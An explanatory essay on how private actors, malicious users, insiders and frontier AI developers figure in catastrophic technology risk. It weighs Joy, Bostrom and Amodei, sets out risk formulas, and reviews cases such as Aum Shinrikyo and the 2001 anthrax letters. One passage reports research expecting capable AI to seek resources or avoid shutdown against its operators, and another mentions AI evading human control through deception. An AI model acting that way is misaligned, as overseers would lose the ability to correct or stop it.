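# Private and non-state actors as a source of danger in powerful technologies, and what this means for regulating frontier AI

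## What does it mean to say the danger lies in who holds a technology?

A non-state actor is a person, group or company that does not act on behalf of a government, such as a terrorist cell or a software company. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, and the treaties that followed placed duties on governments. But private companies develop many of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) gives this broader set of actors as one reason AI is harder to regulate than technologies that began inside government.

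Some writers argue that the danger of a powerful technology depends as much on who holds it as on what it can do, and that arms control built around governments therefore misses the individuals, armed groups and companies that now matter. This argument combines several claims that need different evidence.

### The parts of danger

Analysts of national security often write risk as a product:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, where Threat = Intent × Capability

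The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, uses both formulas. A threat is an actor with a harmful purpose and the means to pursue it. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, and the consequence is the resulting harm.

"Capability" in this formula means the actor's capability, which depends on both what the technology can do and whether the actor can get it. It is clearer to treat these separately and divide danger into four parts: what the technology can do (capability), who can get it (access), what those people want (intent) and what holds them back (restraint). Restraint covers everything that stands in the actor's way, including laws, technical locks, fear of retaliation and the target's defences.

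A wedding photographer's camera drone shows how the parts combine. Its capability is modest, since it only carries a small load to a point the pilot can see on a screen. The photographer has access to the drone but no wish to hurt anyone, and she would lose her business if she flew it into a crowd. A man with a grudge against a local politician may have the same drone but a different intent. The restraints on him are also weaker, since a man who is ready to go to prison has little fear of the police. An army that buys ten thousand drones has far more access than either of them, but it is restrained by a chain of command, the laws of war and an enemy who can shoot back.

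A product can also become more capable after it is sold. The World Economic Forum (2022) warned that open-source AI and light onboard processors can turn photography drones into lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack a target without a human pilot. It also warned that nobody has a practical way to stop the adapted code from spreading. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) points out that software spreads by copying, whereas a large swarm of armed drones may take the resources of a larger actor. A man with a grudge could therefore have the same software as an army but be unable to field such a swarm.

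The parts of the formula affect one another. Attackers adapt to defences, for example. The Federation of American Scientists therefore treats the formula as a heuristic and warns against reading it as a literal equation. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on AI and security, Qi Haotian argues that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight and materials cross borders easily. Similarly, a deepfake (a fabricated video or recording) does limited harm alone but much more as part of an organised campaign against a fragile society. Qi calls this contextual risk, as distinct from capability risk.

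Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from having a given tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a specialist's from 40% to 45%. The uplift is two percentage points for the novice and five for the specialist, although the novice's chance has tripled. A very capable tool may give almost no uplift to someone who could already do the work, or to someone who remains stuck at a step the tool doesn't help with.

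### Malicious users, developers and insiders

Writers on AI use "non-state actor" for very different people. Kyle Chan, whose essay opens the Brookings collection, means individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations that use AI for harmful ends. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language report from Tsinghua University on the misuse of AI, uses the term the same way. These are malicious users who cause harm with technology that others built. Their intent is bad by definition, so policy against them relies mainly on limiting access and on restraint.

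The national security lawyer Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, writes instead about the corporations, universities and individuals that own the technology, data and expertise on which armies and intelligence services now depend. One of his cases is the AI company Anthropic, which prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the US Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. In this case, a private developer was setting limits on what a government could do. Even if a developer means no harm, Kris worries about what restrains it, because it does not answer to voters.

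An insider is an employee, contractor or officer who misuses access that an institution, such as a company or government laboratory, gave them. A soldier who takes a weapon from the depot for his own purposes is a non-state actor in that moment, even though the army pays his wages, because he is not acting on the government's behalf. Lack of access stops most malicious users but not insiders, so restraints on insiders have to work inside the institution. During the Cold War the United States developed Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone, whether a thief or the officer with custody, from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Trager recounts that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union.

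These categories can overlap. The Federation of American Scientists describes state-backed proxies, private contractors and volunteer networks in cyber operations, which let a government deny its involvement. A criminal gang that breaks into a network on a government's orders is acting for a state, and the victim may have no way to know.

### Frontier developers and rules for states

Much of the debate about private developers concerns the small group that builds frontier AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical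 weapon, and evading human control through deception. The definition uses the word "could" because developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous capabilities a new model will have. It excludes narrow systems, such as one that only searches for toxic compounds, so some dangerous AI falls outside the frontier category.

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Nearly all are private companies, including the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their decisions affect what a malicious user can get. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a customer or close an account, but it cannot control who uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

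State-centred regulation places duties on governments, which must then control the people and companies under their jurisdiction. A treaty that obliges its members to stop their citizens from making a weapon is an example. A national law that orders a company to test its models is not, even though a state wrote it, because the duty falls directly on the company. Entity-based regulation, in which features of the developing organisation trigger the rules, is one way to write such a law. The claim that treaties between states cannot reach these companies is a criticism of state-centred regulation, but it is easily confused with the claim that states cannot reach them, which is not.

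### Three claims that need separate evidence

The weak version of the claim is that the harm a technology does depends on who holds it as well as on what it can do. The claim would gain support if the same technology did very different amounts of harm in different hands, and lose support, at least for that technology, if the harm were the same whoever held it. The drone example is enough to make the weak claim plausible, but the claim is of little use to a legislator because it does not identify which holders are dangerous.

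The comparative version does identify them, because it is the claim that non-state holders are now as dangerous as states. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised the alarm about individuals in 2000. More recently, Trager has suggested one could argue that during the Cold War only the leaders of the nuclear states could cause a global catastrophe, whereas the spread of biological techniques has given many individuals that potential. His main case is a 2012 Dutch experiment in which researchers used relatively common laboratory methods to make the H5N1 influenza virus far more contagious. This case is weaker than it first looks, because the people who did the experiment were researchers with a laboratory, and their changes also made the virus less deadly.

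"As dangerous" can mean two things here. It can refer to the worst that a non-state actor could do, in which case experiments that measure uplift are the right evidence. It can also refer to the harm one should expect, which depends on intent and restraint too, so the record of actual attacks matters as well. The Federation of American Scientists judges that the minimum capability needed for sophisticated cyber operations has fallen. But it also reports that practical, experimental obstacles in biology remain significant, and that major military powers remain central because they have the resources and institutions to put AI to use. AI also helps states, so a tool that doubles what everyone can do makes a small group more dangerous without bringing it any closer to matching an army.

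For private developers, the comparison needs different evidence, about what companies have done with their power and who was able to stop them. Kris documents a large transfer of capability to companies. For example, SpaceX and its satellite service Starlink are essential to Ukrainian military command. But in his account, states keep the power to punish, and they use it. He sees danger both from companies that limit governments and from governments that dominate companies.

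The regulatory version of the claim is that rules addressed to states fail because the danger comes from private actors. This follows only if governments cannot, or will not, pass their duties on to the people under their jurisdiction. Evidence for it would be cases in which states accepted an obligation and private actors carried on regardless. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the obvious evidence against it. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, argues that the treaty aimed mainly at states but still limited terrorists' access indirectly, because governments had to regulate the institutions, companies and individuals within their borders.

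Zheng doubts that the method will transfer to AI, where the entry threshold is low and commercial use is everywhere. Michael O'Hanlon, in the same collection, adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large physical footprint that makes weapons programmes easier to verify. Both points are strong for malicious users but weaker for frontier developers. As Chan observes, American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the top models, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. Their governments could reach most of the developers if they wanted to. The regulatory claim could therefore be right about malicious users but wrong about frontier developers.

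Nuclear weapons show that the weak claim can be true while the other two are false. It matters a great deal whether a terrorist group or an army has a warhead. Yet no terrorist group has acquired one, and Brookings (2021) attributed this partly to powerful states holding the technology and having strong incentives to keep it from others. States remained the more dangerous holders, and rules addressed to them did much to reduce the danger. The same analysis argued that AI would be different because it is easier to acquire and needs less capital. That is truer of using an AI model than of training one at the frontier, which Anderljung and colleagues treat as resource-intensive.

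### Capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands

A serious objection to the whole approach is that some harms require no malicious actor, and changing who holds the technology would not remove them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that analysts had mostly sorted the risks into misuse and accident, and that some fit neither category. Their examples include the possibility that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Trager describes how faster delivery systems and better targeting could push a government to commit to a nuclear strike before it is certain that an attack has begun, a pressure that puts even two cautious governments in danger from each other.

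Accidents raise a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, when the parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster, even if nobody is malicious or negligent. The formula for threat, intent multiplied by capability, is poorly suited to such accidents because, read literally, it gives a well-meaning laboratory a threat of zero, however dangerous the technology it handles.

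Loss of control is the extreme case. Some researchers expect that gaining resources or avoiding shutdown would help a sufficiently capable AI system achieve almost any goal, and that the system might do so against its operators' wishes. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described controlled demonstrations of such behaviour as early and limited evidence, and reported critics' complaint that many of the test set-ups encouraged it. If the researchers are right, a good owner is not enough to prevent the danger, and it matters little whether the owner is a company or a ministry.

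It still matters who holds the technology. Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, suggests that some institutions run hazardous systems safely for long periods through constant monitoring, clear responsibility and a readiness to stop work when something looks wrong. For accidents, then, the holder's competence and discipline matter more than its intentions. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that such habits easily survive rapid innovation and competitive pressure. Competitive pressure affects both private developers and rival governments.

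## Why would wider access raise the risk if few people want to do harm?

The non-state actors discussed here are mostly malicious users. Discipline and competence can make a laboratory safer, but they don't stop an outsider who can do the same work and wants to hurt people. Such people are rare, but when a very large number of people have access to a technology, even a tiny share of them can still be a lot of people.

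### From rare materials to knowledge

Joy (2000) notes in *Why the future doesn't need us* that building a nuclear weapon in the twentieth century required, at least for a time, raw materials that were almost impossible to obtain and information that governments kept secret. Biological and chemical weapons also tended to require large programmes. These requirements prevented nearly everyone from building such weapons, whatever their intentions.

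Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would remove the barriers because they would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. These technologies could also copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus keeps spreading after its release, so the harm no longer depends on how much the attacker can build. As an example of a malicious individual, Joy gave Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

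Joy also noted that government laboratories had developed the technologies behind the older weapons, largely for military use, while companies were doing almost all the work on the newer ones, for commercial use and large profits. He worried that commercial work is harder to monitor. A government could do its nuclear weapons research in a few secret laboratories, and the radioactivity from a test was easy to measure. Genetic engineering has no clear line between civilian and military work, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, which have trade secrets to protect. Joy did not claim that government scientists had behaved better, and he found it striking that the Manhattan Project's physicists kept building the atomic bomb after Germany, their original reason for doing so, had surrendered.

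Joy thought it quite likely that molecular assemblers, machines that build products atom by atom, would arrive within twenty years, and nobody has built one. He also overstated his case when he wrote that knowledge alone would be enough, at least for biology, where making a weapon still takes a great deal of practical skill. But a weaker version of his argument holds. If governments cannot guard the materials for a weapon, the danger depends much more on how many people know how to make it and what those people want.

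### Ability and malice

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up Joy's argument and suggested that people who are more able to do harm may tend to be less inclined to do it. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, and few people like that want to kill strangers.

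Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation. It could guide an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months, correcting mistakes along the way. A disturbed loner would then have the ability of a trained virologist without the years of discipline that training demands. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with a similar idea: few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but AI could give the skills to those who want to.

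Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is a difficulty for the claim that skilled people are less likely to want to do harm. Amodei replies that if only skilled people can carry out an attack, every successful attacker will be skilled, whatever the link between skill and malice in the wider population. Everyone who has climbed Everest is fit, but that doesn't tell us whether unfit people would like to climb it. The reply is sound, but it also means we can't use the record of successful attacks to show that the claim is true. Amodei relies instead on crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings, where people with the motive do act, but this evidence is only suggestive because it concerns a different kind of crime.

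### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considered what would happen if lack of ability no longer stopped anyone from causing mass destruction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagined instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that banned nuclear physics could not stop scientists elsewhere from rediscovering the method, and it would struggle to confiscate the ingredients because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

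Bostrom argued that what he called the apocalyptic residual would then destroy cities. This is the small share of people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Their motives might include ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

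A technology can also be dangerous without being so easy to use. Bostrom compared two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year. In the first, they produce one bulky nuclear device, and most cities would probably survive. In the second, they produce a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, so one successful group is enough to cause a catastrophe. He argued that it would be unreasonable to be confident that nobody will discover such a technology, though he did not claim that anyone will.

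The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical, writing in his reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He also worried that extreme cases are a poor basis for policy. Bostrom's thought experiment does not resolve his objection about data, because it describes the consequences of a technology that nobody has found.

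### A simple formula for the risk

The argument is easier to examine with numbers. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how it works:

Expected successful attacks a year = N × p × q

N is the number of people able to attempt an attack, p is the share of them willing to do so in a given year, and q is the share of the willing who persist and succeed.

Suppose only 10,000 specialists have the ability to carry out an attack, one in 10 million of them is willing to try in a given year, and a willing specialist has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. Now suppose AI gives 100 million people enough ability to try. One in a million of them is willing, which is ten times the specialists' rate, but as novices they succeed only 1% of the time. The expected number is now 100,000,000 ×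 0.000001 × 0.01 = 1 a year.

If attacks happen independently and average one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

| Case | N | p | q | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Wide access | 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
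| Wide access, newcomers no more willing than specialists | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Wide access, very few succeed | 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |

The third row removes Amodei's correlation, so the newcomers are exactly as peaceful as the specialists. The expected number of attacks is still a thousand times higher than with specialists alone. Most of the increase therefore comes from the number of people who can try, and the correlation only adds to it. The argument still holds if the claim about ability and malice is wrong.

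The value of q matters more. If only one willing person in 10,000 succeeds, the expected number of attacks falls from one a year to one a century, which is still a hundred times the risk from specialists alone. Attacks could therefore remain rare, as a sceptic might argue, even if wider access has made them much more likely, as Amodei argues.

Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilisation, would reduce the risk of devastation from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%, even though it would halve the expected number of attacks. The reduction is small because devastation depends on whether there are enough willing people, and nobody knows how many it would take. It might take one person with a pathogen or hundreds with bombs. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual, a change of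 about 0.3 orders of magnitude, would leave too few people in roughly 10% of cases for the narrower range and 5% for the wider one.

### Would people who could attack do so?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not sustain. In the formula, the first three reasons lower p and the lack of patience lowers q.

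He replies that this is weak protection. Motives can change for no obvious reason, and the methods of mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although he knows of no new technology that explains the change. Ideological terrorists can also be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. And however few people want to kill as many others as possible, only one of them has to succeed.

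The point about fashion is the strongest part of the reply because it undermines the assumption that attacks are independent. If killers copy one another, p could stay close to zero for years and then jump after the first attack that makes the news, so a long quiet period would be weak evidence that p is low. Bostrom expected that the same jump would follow the destruction of the first city.

The claim that an attack only has to happen once is weaker, because it leaves out how long we would have to wait for one. The chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 10% at a rate of 0.01 a year, and about 0.1% at a rate of 0.0001. Amodei's reply makes it hard to believe that the risk is zero, but it doesn't show which of these rates is closer to the truth. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

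AI may affect how often attacks succeed more than how willing people are to attempt them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars that do not involve the great powers could increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism. It concludes that AI capabilities leaking out of such wars are highly likely to raise the success rate of attacks but unlikely to raise the number of attempts. These are expert judgements, made with only moderate confidence and expressed on a scale that British intelligence analysts use.

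### Hands-on skill

How much AI raises q depends on which part of the task is hard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the chance of a successful biological attack by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack has five stages and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If an AI model doubles the novice's chance at two of the stages, the overall chance rises to about 4%.

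Now suppose that one of the five stages takes manual skill, such as keeping a culture alive, and that a novice has a 0.4% chance of managing it. The chance of completing all five stages falls to about 0.01%. Even a perfect adviser that made the other four stages certain could not raise it above 0.4%. The need for manual skill is the best reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn a loner into a virologist, since reading about a technique is very different from being able to do it.

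But this protection is weaker than it looks. If 100 million people could attempt an attack and one in a million were willing to, there would be 100 attempts a year. If each had a 0.4% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.4 a year, with about a 33% chance of at least one. A single difficult stage keeps the risk low only if some of the other stages are difficult too. An attacker may also have more than one way through a stage. Two independent routes with a 40% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one works. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that simply multiplying the stages' probabilities can understate the risk for this reason.

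*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues, citing Sandberg and Nelson (2020), that a tool can matter by making several steps a little easier, even if it does not transform any one of them. The paper judges that ESM3, a biological AI model, could help with four of the seven steps in a biological attack, although it describes this judgement as subjective.

There is better evidence that AI can supply knowledge than that it can supply skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took an AI model for drug discovery and rewarded it for toxicity. In six hours it generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, but only as computer designs that somebody would still have had to make. The same paper reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity had expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030,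 but tests showed that it already had. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed, which is closer to practical skill than textbook knowledge is but still isn't the same as doing the experiment.

Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If q triples from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the wide-access case goes from one attack a century to three. However, Anthropic was testing its own products, and only laboratory trials with novices can establish how much of the AI's advice they could use.

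### How bad the attacks would be

So far the formula counts a poisoning that kills ten people and a pandemic that kills millions as one attack each. Multiplying by S, the average number of deaths in a successful attack, gives the expected deaths per year.

Suppose malicious users carry out one attack a year that kills 1,000 people, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million. Expected deaths are then 1,000 a year from malicious users and 100,000 a year from states. If the yearly private attack killed 10 million people instead, malicious users would cause more expected deaths than states. If an attack that large happened only once a century, the two would be equal. Whether malicious users are more dangerous than states therefore depends much more on whether one of them could start a pandemic than on how often they attack with conventional means.

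Nobody knows the chance of a nuclear war. Bostrom cites a study of near misses that put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding one below 50%, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk of war had always been very low.

A formula that assumes malice is rare also fits states badly. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the number of actors (N) is tiny, but the probability that any one of them would attack (p) can be much higher than one in a million. If only the side that strikes first would survive, as in one of Bostrom's cases, fear alone could lead a leader with ordinary motives to attack, whereas the danger from individuals comes from unusual motives.

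### Defenders gain access too

Wider access also helps the people who protect us. A hospital, a police force or a software company can use the same AI that an attacker uses. Defences that stop attacks lower q, and defences that limit the damage lower S, so they could cancel out some or all of the increase in N.

How much AI helps defenders depends on what they lack. Amodei is fairly hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks enough investment could let defence keep up. He is less hopeful about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for millions of people very quickly. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but someone would still have to manufacture and administer it. The attacker, by contrast, may lack the knowledge that AI provides.

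Some useful defences, such as screening DNA orders, need no new knowledge. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. American law did not require them to screen their orders. Screening would make it harder for an attacker to obtain the physical DNA, however good the attacker's AI was.

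Joy was much more pessimistic about technical defences, or "shields". He thought a shield against self-replicating technologies would come too late and be at least as dangerous as what it was meant to stop. He instead proposed relinquishment, in which societies would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up some kinds of research. Amodei rejects this as too pessimistic. Bostrom considers a general halt unrealistic but would slow particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the defences arrive first.

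### Remedies that give governments more power

Bostrom doubted that anyone could eliminate the apocalyptic residual, so he looked for ways to stop its members from acting. The first was extremely effective policing. He imagined a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene before an attack. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. The second was global governance strong enough to make every state control its own population, because a pandemic could start in a single state that refused.

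Both remedies would concentrate power in governments, or in a single world government. Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance on this scale could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that a bad ideology that captured a world government might stay in power permanently. He called a surveillance system that is built but not fully used "turnkey totalitarianism". He concluded only that the possibility of a technology like easy nukes is a reason to build such a system, to be weighed against other considerations.

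That reason for watching everyone is strong when anyone can succeed and a single success is catastrophic. It is much weaker when most attempts fail at a few physical stages, because governments can then watch those stages instead. Bostrom also suggested checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies supply DNA. Measures like these work best while an attack still takes specialist training and equipment and the people who could carry one out are few enough to check.

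## Have non-state groups or states done more harm with such technologies?

States have killed far more people with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than malicious users and insiders have. Two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in 1945, while the worst private attack in the table below killed 13. The death tolls for state programmes are rounded estimates, and historians dispute several of them. Death tolls also don't explain why private attempts did so little damage, and the reasons matter a great deal if AI removes some of the obstacles.

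| Case | Resources | Aim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, 1990–93 | Millions of dollars, a few trained scientists | Mass killing | No known human victims | Probably never had a dangerous strain |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, Tokyo, 1995 | The same, plus its own chemical production | Mass killing | 13 dead, over 5,500 injured | Trained people could follow known chemistry |
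| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | According to the FBI, an army laboratory | Never tested in court | 5 dead, 17 ill | According to the FBI, an insider's access |
| A.Q. Khan's network, 1980s–2003 | A state laboratory and private suppliers | Sale of nuclear technology | Transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea | State knowledge, willing companies |
| Anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The Soviet weapons programme | Preparation for war | At least 66 dead | Accident at a military site |
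| Gas in the First World War | National chemical industries | Victory in battle | About 90,000 dead | Large-scale production and use |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | The Manhattan Project | Japan's surrender | About 110,000 to 210,000 dead by the end of the year | A working weapon and the means to deliver it |

### A rich group that failed at biology

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that grew out of a yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided to bring one about. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces the change to 1990, when the sect spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. He draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed leading members of the sect, some of them on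 death row.

The sect's biological programme had plenty of money. Its head had a veterinary background and had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Yet when members sprayed tonnes of material around Tokyo, including near the parliament and an international airport, nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning afterwards.

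Bleek thinks the sect most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium it worked with. Even if it had, he argues, several later obstacles would probably have stopped it. The head of the programme knew about viruses but lacked the practical knowledge of bacteria that mostly comes from working with them. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, likewise said when presenting the study that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained people can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, Center for a New American Security, 2011).

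Aum succeeded with chemical weapons, releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The sect had also killed people with sarin before that attack.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stressed that the sect had failed to carry out a successful biological attack despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Bleek also thinks successful bioterrorism is harder than people often suppose, but he warns against concluding from one very strange case that it is too hard for private groups. He thinks the sect's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. Aum also kept trying after each failure.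 Police collected samples in 1993 after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested the samples until after the attack on the underground.

Fear of such attacks rose sharply in the United States, and several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions about 25 years after Aum's attacks, they had not come true.

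### An attacker inside a government laboratory

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died. In 2010 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the U.S. Army's infectious disease institute, as the sole attacker. Ivins had died in 2008 after an overdose, so the case never went to trial.

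The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Investigators had matched genetic variants in the letters' anthrax to a flask at Ivins's institute. The review found the match consistent with the FBI's explanation but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker needed, or whether the preparation had taken days or months.

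These reservations concern the laboratory evidence. The committee did not review the rest of the investigation, which included more than 10,000 interviews, and took no view on anyone's guilt. According to the Associated Press (2011), the FBI replied that it had relied on traditional detective work as well as science.

If the FBI was right, this was an insider attack, and the attacker's employer had supplied the training, the equipment and the bacteria. Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, a laboratory is still a likely source, because the letters contained a strain that the Army institute had received from Texas in 1981 and that laboratories around the world later shared. A lone attacker who got the bacteria from a laboratory would have avoided the problem that probably defeated Aum, which was obtaining a dangerous strain.

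### Khan's network and the Soviet programme

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of a European company that enriched uranium. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and later ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb. From the 1980s, he and a network of businessmen sold enrichment technology abroad. Workshops and trading companies in several countries supplied the parts. The network began to collapse in 2003, when Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. The government said he had acted without its approval, but many outside analysts doubted this.

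Khan's network depended on private greed and private companies, but his main asset was knowledge from a state programme, and the network's known customers were governments. A terrorist group would have had little use for centrifuges without the buildings, engineers and years of uninterrupted work that a state can provide. In this case a private network spread dangerous technology from one state to others, which counts against the idea that danger passes only from states to terrorists.

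The Soviet biological programme shows how much danger a state can create without attacking anyone. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people, about 13 times as many as the American anthrax letters. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. The Soviet Union had spent years breaking a treaty that banned biological weapons.

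The Soviet biological weapons programme did not need most of its staff to want such weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A terrorist group has to find people who share its aims, whereas a government can pay ordinary scientists and tell them very little. Several states probably still maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes, according to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

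### Capability, intent and the state toll

Governments have also used these weapons deliberately. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians, in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Nazi Germany murdered far more people with poison gas in its extermination camps. Even by the lowest common estimate, the atomic bombs of 1945 killed about 6,000 times as many people as the Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters combined.

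Governments, like private groups, have plainly intended to kill with such technologies, as at Halabja and Hiroshima. Unlike Aum, they could build large organisations to act on that intent and keep them going for years, with their own laws protecting the work. Aum had to hide from the police, and in 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid. The Soviet programme never faced that kind of restraint at home.

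The private actors also depended on states to different degrees. Khan's network could not have existed without Pakistan's programme, and the anthrax attacker may have come from an army laboratory. Aum, the important exception, bought rifles and a helicopter from the former Soviet Union but made its own sarin, so a private group can kill without a government laboratory.

### Can AI replace missing skill?

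Aum lacked practical skill more than money, so it matters whether AI can help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this, run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

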